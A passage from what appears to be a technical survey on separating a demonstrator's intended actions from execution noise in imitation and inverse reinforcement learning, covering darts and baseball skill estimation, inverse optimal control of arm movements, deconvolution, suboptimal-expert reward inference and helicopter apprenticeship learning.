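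Planning again also requires knowing the machine's own noise, which an engineer can measure by sending the same command many times. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera suggest, but did not test, that separating a person's execution noise from the rest of the transition rule could help transfer a policy to someone with a different level of skill.

### How far people allow for their noise

Christopher Harris and Daniel Wolpert proposed in 1998 that people choose movements that keep the scatter of their end points small, given motor noise that grows with the size of the command. Later models added sensory feedback. According to *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021), these models reproduce smooth velocities, the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and the tendency to correct only errors that affect the goal. These results are consistent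 with people planning around their noise, but the evidence is indirect because researchers usually choose a cost function first and then check whether the simulated movements look right.

Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy ran a more direct test in 2003, which resembles the bench example. People had to touch a small target on a screen very quickly, and were penalised for touching a circle that overlapped it. They shifted their aim away from the circle, and shifted it further when the penalty was larger. They won nearly as much as the scatter in their touches allowed. But they knew the rewards and had practised the movement, whereas someone teaching a robot with an unfamiliar joystick may have little idea how large their errors are.

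Darts players seem to allow less for their own noise. In *A Statistician Plays Darts* (2011), Ryan Tibshirani, Andrew Price and Jonathan Taylor worked out where players should aim if their throws scatter in a bell curve around the target. A very accurate player should aim at the triple 20, worth 60 points. Once the standard deviation passes about 16 mm, the triple 19 is better, because its neighbours on the board are worth more than those of the triple 20. A weak player should aim near the middle of the board, a little low and to the left. Tibshirani and colleagues remark that most players aim for the highest-scoring region whatever their skill. They did not measure this, but if they are right, most players are close to unaware demonstrators.

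To find each player's best target, Tibshirani and colleagues needed to know how that player's throws scattered. They had people throw at the centre of a dartboard and recorded only the scores. This meant the target was known but the landing point was uncertain, the reverse of the usual problem in learning from demonstrations. A score of 12, for instance, could come from the single 12, the double 6 or the triple 4, which are far apart.

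Awareness of one's own noise is probably a matter of degree. An operator at the bench whose noise is ±0.2 but who believes it is ±0.1 would aim at 0.9 and lose a quarter of the parts. A learner couldn't distinguish this person from a fully aware one working 0.1 further from the edge by the aim alone, but could by counting how many parts fall.

### Estimating skill when the target is hidden

Archibald and Nieves-Rivera try to estimate from executed actions how precisely a player executes and how well they choose. In their model, each player has a fixed execution noise σ and decision skill β. In each state, σ and β both influence the intended action a, and the executed action u depends on a and σ. The observer knows the rewards on offer and sees u.

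The player chooses by the Boltzmann model with the noise-adjusted value V, so that P(a | s, σ, β) ∝ exp(β V(a, σ)). Summing over the possible targets then gives the probability of the executed action:

P(u | s, σ, β) = Σ_a P(a | s, σ, β) N(u; a, σ²)

where N(u; a, σ²) is the height at u of a bell curve centred on a with variance σ². The noise σ enters this formula twice, because it affects both how far throws scatter and where a sensible player aims. Players in this model know their own noise exactly, though they may still choose badly. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera leave players who misjudge their noise to future work.

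Their method, JEEDS (Joint Estimation of Execution and Decision-making Skill), keeps a table with a probability for every pair of values of σ and β. After each throw, it multiplies every entry by the formula above and rescales the table so the entries sum to one. The estimate of σ is its average, weighted by the probabilities in the table. In games with several steps, the formula uses Q_σ instead of V, and the method must solve the planning equation separately for each σ in the table.

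The table uses pairs because either skill can explain the same throw. A dart may land in a poor region because the player chose a bad target or because they missed a good one. Archibald and Nieves-Rivera also tried keeping a separate list for each skill, which takes less memory. In two of their three games, this version failed to find the noise of players who chose badly.

The experiments used simulated players with known skills and gave each method 1,000 throws. In the first game, players aimed along a line on which the reward switched between 1 and 2 at random places. The second used a dartboard with shuffled numbers. In the third, players had to bring a score of 201 down to exactly zero in as few darts as possible. Some players always picked the best target, some followed the Boltzmann formula, and others picked either the best target or a random one. A "deceptive" player picked the target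 furthest from the best one that still offered a set share of the best expected reward.

Simpler methods were enough for players who always chose the best target. One compares a player's average reward with what a perfect chooser would earn at each noise level, but it fails for poor choosers because it attributes their losses to bad execution. Another assumes that 99% of throws are aimed at one of a short list of sensible targets. It was faster than JEEDS for perfect choosers but also failed when players chose badly.

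On the line game, JEEDS was the only method to find the noise of the worst Boltzmann players, whose aiming achieved less than a quarter of the gain that good aiming offers over random aiming. It also worked for players who sometimes aimed at random, so it didn't depend on the Boltzmann formula being right. It did worse with deceptive players on both dartboard games, but still better than the alternatives.

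Decision skill was harder to estimate than noise. On the shuffled dartboard, which has a radius of 170 mm, estimates of decision skill were very inaccurate for players whose noise exceeded about 100 mm. Such a player's darts land all over the board and beyond it, so they reveal little about where the player aimed. JEEDS also received the reward as an input, which a robot learner usually lacks. A learner that has to infer the reward must estimate one more unknown from the same throws.

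### Lopsided and changing noise

JEEDS describes a player's noise with a single number. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald dropped that restriction in Monte Carlo Skill Estimation, which for darts estimates the horizontal spread, the vertical spread and the correlation between them. With β, that makes four unknowns. A table with 33 values for each unknown would have almost 1.2 million entries, and every entry would need updating after each throw.

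They use a particle filter instead, which keeps a manageable number of complete guesses, or particles. Each particle holds one value for each of the four unknowns. The procedure they settled on had 1,000 particles and ran as follows:

1. Draw the particles at random from the allowed range and give them equal weight.
2. After each throw, multiply each particle's weight by the probability of that throw under the particle's values.
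3. From time to time, draw a new set of particles. Take 90% from the old set, favouring those with high weights, and draw the rest afresh from the full range.
4. Shift every particle's values slightly at random, so that copies of the same guess spread out and can follow changes in skill.

The estimate is the weighted average of the particles. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald measured its error with the Jeffreys divergence between the estimated and true noise distributions, which is zero when they match and has no upper limit. After 100 throws by players with randomly chosen noise, the new method averaged between 1 and 2. JEEDS averaged about 9 for players who chose perfectly and 12 to 15 for the others. For the 14% of players whose noise was nearly the same in all directions, both methods scored below 2. The improvement therefore came from dropping the assumption that noise is the same in all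 directions, which was false for most of these players.

The particle filter also recovered soon after a sudden change in skill, while JEEDS never fully did. When skill changed gradually, the filter's error rose above 5 and was still growing at the end, so a demonstrator who tires steadily over a session would be a difficult case.

Nieves-Rivera and Archibald then applied both methods to public data on baseball pitches. A separate model supplied the reward for each position against a particular batter. Maps of expected reward by Archibald and Nieves-Rivera show that the best aim changes with the pitcher's noise here too. The later study used three pitchers who allowed few walks per inning in 2021 and three who allowed many. A walk is a free advance for the batter after four bad pitches, so few walks suggest good control.

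JEEDS and the particle filter both found less scatter on average among pitchers with few walks, but the evidence is thin. For the particle filter, the difference came entirely from one pitcher with many walks, Jake Diekman, whose estimated scatter, measured as the determinant of the covariance matrix, was 0.153. The other two pitchers with many walks scored 0.017 and 0.024, within the range of 0.011 to 0.030 for the pitchers with few. The methods also disagreed about individual pitchers. JEEDS estimated that Corey Kluber would hit the strike zone 42% of the time if he aimed at the middle of it, while the particle filter estimated 90%. The true figure is unknown because nobody recorded where he was aiming.

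*Decision-making and execution skill estimation in continuous action space domains* (Nieves-Rivera, 2025) brings this line of work together and adds a preliminary study of how useful the estimates are in practice.

### Recovering the costs behind a movement

Skill estimation methods take the reward as given and estimate the noise. Schultheis and colleagues instead take the noise as given and infer the costs that a person is minimising in arm and eye movements, a problem called inverse optimal control.

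In their model, the state s includes the position and velocity of the hand, and a is the command that the person sends to the muscles. For a single command signal, a simplified version is

s_{t+1} = A s_t + B(1 + c ε_t) a_t + ξ_t

where A and B describe the mechanics of the arm, ε_t is standard Gaussian noise and ξ_t is noise that doesn't depend on the command. The executed action is u = (1 + cε)a, so larger commands have larger errors. The person chooses commands to minimise

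E[Σ_t (s_tᵀ M_t s_t + a_tᵀ W_t a_t)]

The matrix M_t sets the penalty for being in the wrong place or moving at the wrong speed, and W_t sets the penalty for effort, which applies to the intended command. The person also sees the state imperfectly, so they act on a running estimate ŝ_t and send the command a_t = −L_t ŝ_t. The gains L_t account for the noise, so this person is noise-aware.

The researcher records only the states. Both the command and the executed force are hidden, as are the person's perceptions. Since the person's estimate ŝ_t depends on everything they have perceived so far, the next state depends on the whole history and not just on the present state. Schultheis and colleagues deal with this by keeping track of what the person probably believes. For any candidate set of costs, they compute the probability of a recording in these steps:

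1. Work out how a person with these costs would act and update their estimate.
2. Start with a bell curve for the person's estimate ŝ_t, given the states recorded so far.
3. Predict the next state and the next estimate together. Multiplying the noise by an uncertain command gives a distribution that is not a bell curve, so replace it with the bell curve that has the same mean and variance.
4. Read off the probability of the state that was in fact recorded next, use that state to update the bell curve for ŝ, and repeat.

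The product of these probabilities is the approximate likelihood, and a search routine looks for the costs that make it largest.

Schultheis and colleagues tried to recover the costs of effort, final speed and final acceleration from simulated reaches. With 100 reaches, the errors in the logarithms of these costs averaged 0.024, 0.021 and 0.031, which are errors of 2 or 3% if the logarithms are natural.

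They then repeated the estimation with the wrong noise model. Leaving out the noise that grows with the command raised the average error in natural logarithms from 0.027 to 1.766, which means the estimates were off by a factor of almost six. Replacing that noise with constant noise of the right average size reduced the error to 0.702, or a factor of about two. A researcher with real data wouldn't know that average size without already knowing the costs.

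Karg and colleagues' result helps explain why the errors are so large. Constant noise leaves the best average movement unchanged, so a learner that assumes constant noise has to attribute all the caution in a movement to the person's cost function. The wrong noise model also incorrectly predicts how much movements should vary, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Schultheis and colleagues also fitted the model to a rhesus monkey's recorded reaches, and movements simulated from the fitted costs looked much like the real ones. This resemblance is weak evidence that the costs were right. Karg and colleagues estimated both the costs and the noise from simulated movements and reproduced the mean and variance of the hand's position and velocity almost perfectly. But in the version where noise grows with the command, one estimated cost weight was almost five times its true value.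 The estimated strength of the motor noise was within 3% of the true value, but some estimates of the perceptual noise were hundreds of times too large.

*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to nonlinear mechanics, such as those of a jointed arm or a pendulum, by using a linear approximation around each point of the movement. Its model includes noise in the person's muscles and senses, and also lets the person choose somewhat randomly, as in maximum causal entropy. A movement can therefore vary because of the choice as well as its execution.

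### When the margin is worth copying

If the demonstrator is a program, an engineer can decide how much noise it should plan for. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, found that planning for more noise than the learner will face can work better than planning for the same amount.

The experts were programs trained to make a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog walk. They had full information about the body's position and motion, while the learner had to imitate them from the three most recent camera images. The learner controlled the body, and the expert supplied the action it would have taken in each situation. All learners were trained and tested with motor noise of standard deviation 0.2, but the experts had trained with standard deviations from 0.1 to 0.5.

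Some experts trained with noise above 0.2 were better to imitate than the one trained at 0.2. They chose actions that were easier to predict from the images, and their learners earned more reward. The gain was substantial for the humanoid and modest for the dog.

Song and colleagues suggest a reason. In many situations a range of actions will work, and an expert with perfect control can choose any of them, perhaps opposite ends of the range in two situations that look alike. An expert with motor noise prefers actions that would still work if they came out slightly wrong. Those choices may vary less between similar situations, so a learner that can't quite tell the situations apart makes smaller errors. They note that this need not happen in every task. With too much noise, no action may be safe against every error, and the expert's choices could become less consistent.

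At the bench, a learner with steady motors but a poor camera might misjudge the edge by up to 0.1 in either direction. It would push about half the parts onto the floor if it copied an expert that always stopped exactly at the edge, but none if it copied one that stopped 0.2 short. The second expert left that margin because its hand was shaky, but the learner needs it because of its camera error.

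The benefit disappeared when Song and colleagues removed the motor noise from the learner's environment. The best expert to imitate was then one trained without added noise.

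## When the intention can be recovered from the data

Most of the methods in the previous section started with part of the answer. JEEDS and the particle filter received the reward, and the inverse optimal control method of Schultheis and colleagues received the noise. A learner that has only recordings of states and executed actions has neither, so the intended policy may not be identifiable, meaning that no number of recordings would be enough to determine it.

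### Different intentions, same recordings

Suppose that an operator's executed movements in some state follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 4. If intention and noise are independent, their variances add. The intended movements could therefore have variance 1 and the noise variance 3, or the other way round. Both accounts predict the same bell curve, but they disagree about what the operator meant. For an executed movement of 2, the best estimate of the intended movement is

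1/(1 + 3) × 2 = 0.5 in the first case

3/(3 + 1) × 2 = 1.5 in the second

The remaining uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 0.87 in both cases, so a learner that picked the wrong split would be just as confident as one that picked the right one. The data also fit two extremes: the hand is perfectly steady and the operator meant exactly 2, or the operator always means 0 and all the variation is noise. More recordings would measure the total variance of 4 more precisely, but they wouldn't show how much comes from intention and how much from noise.

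The same thing happens with keys and menu items. Sriraman and colleagues give a counterexample with a single state. One expert always intends the action a* and trembles at rate α. A second expert trembles at a lower rate η but has the intended policy

π = (1 − α)/(1 − η) × δ + (α − η)/(1 − η) × ν

where δ is the policy that always chooses a*. The second expert does on purpose some of what the first does by accident. Adding the second expert's trembles gives

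(1 − η)π + ην = (1 − α)δ + αν

which is exactly how the first expert behaves. The two-key operator from earlier, who presses right in 18% of recordings, is a case of this. If ν is uniform, all of these operators produce the same recordings:

| Share of presses meant as left | η | Share recorded as right | Chance that a recorded right was meant as left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.36 | 18% | 100% |
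| 90% | 0.2 | 18% | 50% |
| 82% | 0 | 18% | 0% |

If left is the correct key, the operator in the top row has a perfect policy, while the one in the bottom row intends to press the wrong key almost one time in five. A learner meant to match the operator's performance without slips can't determine which of these standards to meet.

### Removing known noise

The ambiguity disappears if the learner knows the noise distribution. For trembles, it subtracts the slips and rescales:

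π(a | s) = (p(a | s) − η ν(a | s)) / (1 − η)

Here p(a | s) is how often action a is recorded in state s. With η = 0.2 and uniform ν, the operator intends to press left with probability (0.82 − 0.1)/0.8 = 0.9. The learner still needs enough recordings to estimate p in every state that matters, and the number needed can grow exponentially with the length of the task.

For continuous actions, statisticians call the equivalent calculation deconvolution. It uses the characteristic function φ(t) = E[exp(itx)], which breaks the distribution of a variable x down into waves of different frequencies t. High frequencies carry the fine detail, such as whether the distribution has one peak or two peaks close together. When intention and noise are independent, their characteristic functions multiply, so the learner can divide the noise out:

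φ_a(t) = φ_u(t) / φ_ε(t)

It then turns φ_a back into a distribution of intended actions.

Because φ_ε(t) shrinks as t grows, dividing by it magnifies any error in φ_u. For Gaussian noise, φ_ε(t) = exp(−σ²t²/2), which shrinks extremely fast. With n recordings, the estimate of φ_u(t) is typically off by about 1/√n. The table shows roughly how many recordings the learner needs to estimate φ_a(t) to within 0.1 when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

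| Frequency t | Length of the wave | Recordings needed, Gaussian noise | Recordings needed, Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 | 5,500 | 900 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 810,000 | 3,000 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 890 million | 8,100 |

The Laplace distribution has a sharp peak, and its characteristic function falls only as a power of t. Smoother noise removes more of the detail in the intentions. *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise* (Capitao-Miniconi, Gassiat and Lehéricy, 2024) describes the usual pattern in this literature, in which the error can fall as a power of n for Laplace-type noise, but only as a power of log n for noise as smooth as the Gaussian.

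This slowness applies to estimating the shape of the intended distribution. The intended variance is much easier to estimate, because it is the executed variance minus σ². A learner that assumes bell-shaped intentions therefore needs far less data, but it would miss that an operator sometimes means to pass an obstacle on the left and sometimes on the right.

An engineer can measure the noise by telling the demonstrator what to aim at, as Tibshirani and colleagues did with darts players. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald also mention a controlled study of baseball pitchers in which the researchers could specify the target. Noise measured on one task may not carry over to another, however. *Play Like the Pros?* (2020), a study of professional darts, uses a separate noise distribution for each target region because professionals practise throwing at particular parts of the board. An operator could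 likewise be steadier in movements they have practised, so the noise in the engineer's test may differ from the noise in the demonstrations. If the test gives a noise variance of 1 when the true figure is 3, the learner will infer 1.5 in the example above instead of 0.5.

### One intended action in each state

Another way to divide the variance between intention and noise is to assume that the demonstrator always intends the same action in a given state. All the variance of 4 is then noise. If the noise also averages zero, the intended action is the mean of the executed ones, whatever the size or shape of the noise.

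With discrete actions there is no mean to take, but the most frequent action can play the same part. Sriraman and colleagues add two limits to make this work. The tremble rate η can be at most α, and the noise distribution ν can't give any single action a probability above ρ. The intended action then appears with probability at least 1 − α and any other action with probability at most αρ. The intended action is certain to be the most common if 1 − α > αρ, or

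α(1 + ρ) < 1

With ten keys and uniform noise, ρ is 0.1 and α can be as high as 0.9, so even if nine presses in ten were random, the intended key would still be pressed more often than any other. If slips might all land on one wrong key, ρ is 1 and α has to be below one half.

Even when the intention can be recovered, the tremble rate η is only partly identifiable. If an operator always intends to press left but presses right 18% of the time, η is 0.36 if the tremble distribution ν is uniform over left and right, but 0.18 if every draw from ν is right. This ambiguity doesn't matter if the goal is only to recover the intended action.

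The assumption causes errors when people have more than one good option. If an operator steers left around a pole half the time and right the other half, the mean action steers straight into the pole. With keys, if the operator deliberately chose right one time in ten, those choices would count as slips. Sriraman and colleagues have in mind tasks such as mathematics, where an expert can have one correct answer. They expect that a weaker condition on the gap between the intended action and the noise would also work.

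The assumption also depends on what the learner counts as a state. In continuous tasks the same state rarely recurs, so the learner must pool similar ones. If the operator deliberately moves differently at 10 mm and 12 mm from the pole, but the learner treats these positions as the same state, the difference will look like noise.

An intermediate assumption is that the intended actions lie within a limited range and the noise is Gaussian. Gaussian noise is unbounded, so no part of it can be explained as variation in the intended actions, and unlimited data would determine its standard deviation, σ. In practice σ is hard to estimate because the evidence for it lies in fine details of the distribution, which Gaussian noise hides.

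### Limits and penalties on the noise

An upper limit on the noise gives a range of answers. If an engineer is sure the noise variance is at most 1, the intended variance is between 3 and 4, and an executed movement of 2 came from an average intention between 1.5 and 2. For the two-key operator with uniform ν, a limit of η ≤ 0.2 means that between 82% and 90% of intended presses were left. Such a range may be enough if the robot would do the same thing under every policy in it. The engineer needs evidence other than the recordings to justify the limit, because noise above it would fit the recordings equally well.

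Tangkaratt and colleagues use a softer constraint in VILD, adding a penalty for large noise covariances. The objective already contained such a penalty, but it was too weak, and the estimated covariance could grow so large that learning broke down. A penalty gives the learner a single answer, whereas a limit gives it a range. But if several splits fit about equally well, the answer depends on the strength of the penalty, which the user chooses.

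### Linking states through the reward

A learner can also separate intentions from tremor by how they respond to rewards, since intentions change with the reward and tremor often doesn't. If the operator is aiming at zero, the reward is −ka² and they choose according to the Boltzmann model, their intended movements have variance 1/(2βk). When the experimenter doubles k, the intended variance halves and the noise variance stays the same.

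Suppose the intended variance halves between two states with different stakes, while the noise variance stays the same. If the intended variance was 1 and the noise variance 3, the executed variance falls from 4 to 3.5. If they were 3 and 1, it falls to 2.5. Comparing the two states can therefore separate intended variance from noise variance, which data from one state can't do. The calculation is the same whether or not the operator allows for their own noise, because with a squared penalty and fixed noise they aim at the same place.

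This works because a single formula covers both states. If the learner could choose a separate reward for every state and action, it could explain any pattern of intentions, and the link between the two states would be lost. Nieves-Rivera and Archibald avoid this by supplying the whole reward. Their method lets the decision skill β change between throws, but within a throw the same β applies to every target the player could choose. The inference goes wrong if an operator grips the joystick more carefully when more is at stake. Their execution noise then falls as well, and the learner would wrongly attribute the whole change to their intentions.

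### Repeating the same intention

Suppose a demonstrator tries to do the same thing twice, so that

u₁ = a + ε₁

u₂ = a + ε₂

with independent noise on each attempt. Whatever the two attempts have in common comes from the intention, so their covariance equals the intended variance. In the opening example it would be 1 or 3, which tells the two accounts apart. Half the variance of u₁ − u₂ gives the noise if both attempts are equally noisy.

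Repeated measurements can identify more than the variances. *Deconvolution with unknown noise distribution is possible for multivariate signals* (2020) shows that two repetitions are enough to identify the distribution of the underlying quantity without assuming anything about the shape of the noise, provided that extreme values of that quantity are rare enough. The result holds even when an unknown share of the measurements are outliers. Older results, based on an identity from 1967, required characteristic functions that are never zero. Capitao-Miniconi and colleagues also do without that condition, and they give an estimator of the distribution and the estimator's rate of convergence.

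That rate is slow. For intended actions in a limited range, with a density that has about one derivative, the squared error falls in proportion to (log log n / log n)². Increasing the number of pairs from a thousand to a million cuts it by only slightly more than half. Capitao-Miniconi and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this rate across all the noise distributions they allow. However, their simulations gave good estimates from 500 pairs, so the worst-case rate may not reflect typical performance.

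The demonstrator has to repeat the same intention, not just return to the same state. In the same state they may make a fresh choice, and the two executed actions then have no covariance, even if they carry out each choice precisely. A second camera doesn't help either, because both cameras record the same executed action. The instruction has to be something like "try to do exactly that again", and any change of mind between attempts will count as noise.

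Persistent noise causes the opposite error. If a tired arm sags by the same amount on both attempts, the sag is common to both and looks intended. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) makes the same point about noise within a single demonstration. If noise can be correlated across all time steps, a learner can't distinguish it from the expert's intended actions, so the paper's method assumes that the correlation disappears after a limited number of steps.

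### Constant bias

Even perfect repetition leaves the average error unknown. Suppose an operator's movements average 5 cm to the right. They may have meant 5 cm, or they may have meant 3 cm on a joystick that always adds 2. For any constant b,

u = a + ε = (a − b) + (ε + b)

so the learner can move b from the noise to the intention without changing a single recording. Capitao-Miniconi and colleagues accordingly prove their result "only up to translation". Assuming that noise averages zero picks out one of these explanations, and if the assumption is wrong, the learner will faithfully copy the joystick's fault. At the bench, pushes that average 0.8 could come from someone who means 1.0 and always falls 0.2 short.

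Evidence of the operator's intention has to come from outside the recordings. An engineer could mirror the controls, so that moving the hand right moves the robot left. If an operator means to move the robot 3 cm to the right but their hand drifts 2 cm to the right, the robot would move 5 cm on average with normal controls and 1 cm with mirrored ones. The midpoint, 3 cm, is the intended distance. If the operator meant 5 cm and had no drift, the average would be 5 cm with both. This method assumes that the hand drifts the same way under both arrangements and that the operator controls the robot equally well in both.

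A simpler approach is to ask the operator where they were aiming. Comparing the answers with the executed actions shows both the bias and the spread of the noise. The engineer needs to ask about only a sample of actions. With 100 accurate answers, the estimated noise variance would typically be within about 14% of the true value, and the learner could then treat it as known for the rest of the data. But people can't report every small adjustment in a movement that the robot logs many times a second, and they may describe a slip as deliberate after seeing the result. Random errors in the answers also add to the apparent noise. If the true noise variance is 1 and the errors in the answers have variance 2, the estimated noise variance will be 3.

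### Several demonstrators

Recordings from several people with the same intended policy show how much their noise levels differ, but not how much noise each person has. Suppose the executed movements of two such people in a state have variances of 4 and 6. The difference of 2 must come from their noise, but the noise variances could be 3 and 5 if the intended variance is 1, or 1 and 3 if it is 3. Each new person adds one measured variance and one unknown noise level, so there is always one more unknown than there are measurements.

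The intended variance can't be more than the steadier operator's total variance of 4, so the other operator's noise variance is at least 2. To find the exact values, the engineer has to measure one of these variances separately. If a test shows that the steadier operator's noise variance is 1, the intended variance and the other operator's noise variance are both 3. That one test would be enough for any number of operators. Bias works the same way, because comparing operators reveals how their biases differ but not a bias they all share.

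This fits what Tangkaratt and colleagues found with ten simulated demonstrators. VILD accurately ranked the demonstrators by noise level, which requires only the differences between levels. Its estimates of the levels themselves were also close to the truth, except for the least skilled demonstrators. Comparing demonstrators could not alone have supplied those levels, so they must have come from other parts of the method, such as the penalty and the reward model. The ranking also depends on the demonstrators sharing a policy. If the second operator has more varied intentions, the extra variance of 2 has nothing to do with skill.

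### What imperfect demonstrators reveal about the reward

A learner inferring the reward can sometimes avoid splitting each action into intended and executed parts. It collects all the rewards compatible with the behaviour, called the feasible reward set, and uses imperfect demonstrators to shrink that set. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies one optimal expert alongside several worse ones. For each worse expert, the learner is given a limit ξ on how much less that expert earns than the optimal one from any starting state.

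In the simplest example, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the optimal expert chooses action 1 in a state where another expert chooses action 2. The optimal expert's choice shows only that action 1 is at least as good as action 2. The second expert's choice adds that action 1 is better by at most ξ. If ξ = 0.2, the possible pairs of rewards shrink from 50% to 18% of the unit square.

A worse expert adds no information if they behave exactly like the optimal one or if ξ is so large that any behaviour would satisfy it. An action the worse expert takes can be worse than the optimal one by at most ξ divided by the probability that they take it. If ξ = 0.2 and the expert always takes the action, it is at most 0.2 worse. If they take it by accident once in a hundred times, the limit is 20, which may rule nothing out, so rare slips are weak evidence of how bad a slip is.

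Poiani and colleagues prove that estimating the smaller set never takes less data than estimating the set given by the optimal expert alone. It can take much more when the worse experts behave randomly, because the learner has to estimate the probabilities of rare actions. They assume that the learner can sample what each expert would do in any state.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) defines a version of the feasible set in which the expert's shortfall lies between a known minimum L and maximum U. A minimum above zero is useful because it excludes the reward that is zero everywhere, under which nobody falls short.

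An optimal expert is hard to find when every available demonstrator has shaky hands. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) remove the need for one in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their method still requires a declared limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, and the learner keeps only the rewards that satisfy all the limits. They give two conditions under which the remaining rewards come close to those that make the optimal policy optimal.

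Under the first condition, some weighted mixture of the demonstrators visits each state and takes each action about as often as the optimal policy does, and the demonstrators in that mixture have small limits. Mixing helps if people make different mistakes, but it doesn't remove tremor. Any mixture of the operators with variances 4 and 6 has a variance between 4 and 6, which is still far above a steady operator's.

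The second condition requires that, for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator rules it out. This demonstrator's shortfall is already almost at the declared limit under some correct reward, and would exceed it under the wrong one. No demonstrator has to be nearly optimal, but the limits have to be nearly exact, because a generous limit fails to rule out wrong rewards and one that is too strict can exclude the true reward.

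Kim and colleagues tested the method on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that offered shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew about one portal and ignored the rest. The score measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible policy under the learned reward, so lower is better. With one demonstrator, the new method scored 0.389 and a maximum-entropy method 0.564. With 20, the scores were 0.043 and 0.550. The maximum-entropy method treated frequent behaviour as good, but nearly all demonstrators made the wrong choice at any given portal.

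They also trained a small language model to judge answers to arithmetic problems, using five demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five tools. The learned scores ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, which is worse than guessing.

These demonstrators made mistakes because they didn't know something that at least one other demonstrator knew. People with shaky hands may all know the task perfectly and miss in similar ways, which would make their demonstrations much less informative. The method also needs the declared limits, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance on separate data. For a shaky operator, the limit is the amount of reward they lose to noise, so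 again, setting it well requires some outside knowledge of the noise.

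## Estimating the intention, the noise and the reward together

A learner can separate intention from noise more easily when a pilot flies the same loop several times, because the intention is the same each time. To teach a model helicopter aerobatics, Coates, Abbeel and Ng (2008), in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations*, treated several flights of a manoeuvre as noisy versions of one hidden flight, the one their expert pilot was trying to make. No flight was perfect, but Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) point out in the journal version that repeated flights often go wrong in different ways, so together they can reveal the intended path.

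### Finding the flight the pilot meant

The learner has to match up corresponding moments in the flights before it combines them, because the pilot flies some parts faster on one attempt than on another. If two flights trace the same circle with a radius of 10 m, but one is a quarter of a turn ahead, averaging their positions at each moment gives a circle with a radius of only 7.1 m.

The model of Coates and colleagues describes the hidden flight as a sequence z₁, z₂, … of helicopter states and control settings:

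z_{t+1} = f(z_t) + ξ_t

y_{k,j} = z_{τ(k,j)} + ε_{k,j}

Here f is a rough model of how the helicopter flies, and the noise ξ allows for the model's errors. This equation keeps the hidden flight close to something a helicopter could do. In the other equation, y_{k,j} is moment j of recorded flight k, and it is a noisy copy of moment τ(k, j) of the hidden flight. Each recorded step moves one, two or three steps along the hidden flight. The hidden flight has about twice as many steps as a typical recording, so a flight at normal speed mostly moves two steps at a time.

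The learner knows neither the hidden flight nor the alignment τ, so it alternates between them:

1. Start with a rough alignment, such as one that spaces each recording evenly along the hidden flight.
2. Keep the alignment fixed and estimate the hidden flight with a Kalman smoother. This combines the recordings matched to each moment with what f implies about the moments before and after it.
3. Re-estimate the size of the noise and how often each flight moves one, two or three steps.
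4. Keep the hidden flight fixed and realign each recording by dynamic time warping, which searches efficiently for the most probable match.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

The engineers could also add what they knew about a manoeuvre, for example that a flip in place should stay in one spot. The aligned flights also helped with control, because the engineers could use them to find the errors in f at each point of a manoeuvre. *Apprenticeship Learning for Helicopter Control* contrasts this with earlier work on a robot arm, which used several demonstrations to learn the mechanics but only one to start the search for a controller.

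The helicopter flew every manoeuvre better than the pilot had demonstrated it. Coates and colleagues report the first autonomous loops and the first autonomous tic-tocs, in which the helicopter swings like an upside-down pendulum. It also flew a complete airshow, including the transitions between manoeuvres. These results are good evidence that the inferred paths were worth following, but weaker evidence that they were exactly what the pilot intended, because better control also contributed and an error common to every demonstration would remain in the estimate.

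This model adds noise to the recorded path rather than to the actions, where execution noise occurs. A helicopter that is a metre too low will probably still be too low a moment later, but the model treats the deviations at those two moments as unrelated. In this respect, it is closer to a model of recording errors than to a model of execution errors.

### A reliability for each action

A pilot can repeat a manoeuvre on request, but a taxi driver's recorded trips all have different destinations. Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, wanted to learn what drivers care about from trips that were mostly sensible, with a few that were badly misleading. They gave every recorded action a hidden reliability w between 0 and 1, and put it where the Boltzmann model has β:

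P(u | s, w) = exp(w Q*(s, u)) / Σ_b exp(w Q*(s, b))

At w = 1 this is the Boltzmann model with β = 1. At w = 0 all actions are equally likely, so the recorded action carries no information about the reward. If a driver chooses between two roads, the probability of taking one that is 5 points worse is 0.7% when w = 1 and 38% when w = 0.1. The learner can therefore explain such a choice by a low reliability instead of changing the reward to make the worse road look good. The reliability also limits how strongly an action can affect the reward. The most that a small increase in the action's value can improve the fit is a tenth as large when w = 0.1 as when w = 1.

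Zheng and colleagues needed a prior that expects most reliabilities to be near 1 but tolerates a few near 0. They wrote w = exp(−x²) and gave x a Laplace distribution:

P(x) = (κ/2) exp(−κ|x|)

With κ = 1.5, the value they used, the prior gives w about a 10% chance of being below 0.1. A Gaussian prior with the same height at x = 0 gives about 0.4%, so a learner using it is much slower to treat an action as unreliable.

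The learner then has to find the reward and all the reliabilities together. It uses expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the hidden quantities and re-estimating everything else:

1. Start with a guess at the reward and work out the value of every action.
2. For each recorded action, use Bayes' rule to find the distribution of x under this reward, and from it the average reliability.
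3. Find a reward that fits the recorded actions, with each one weighted by its reliability.
4. Return to step 2 with the new reward, and stop when the reward no longer changes.

Neither update has an exact formula. For step 2, Zheng and colleagues rewrite the Laplace distribution as a mixture of Gaussians with different variances and use random sampling, which usually converged within ten rounds. For step 3, they take a random walk through possible rewards and average the rewards it visits.

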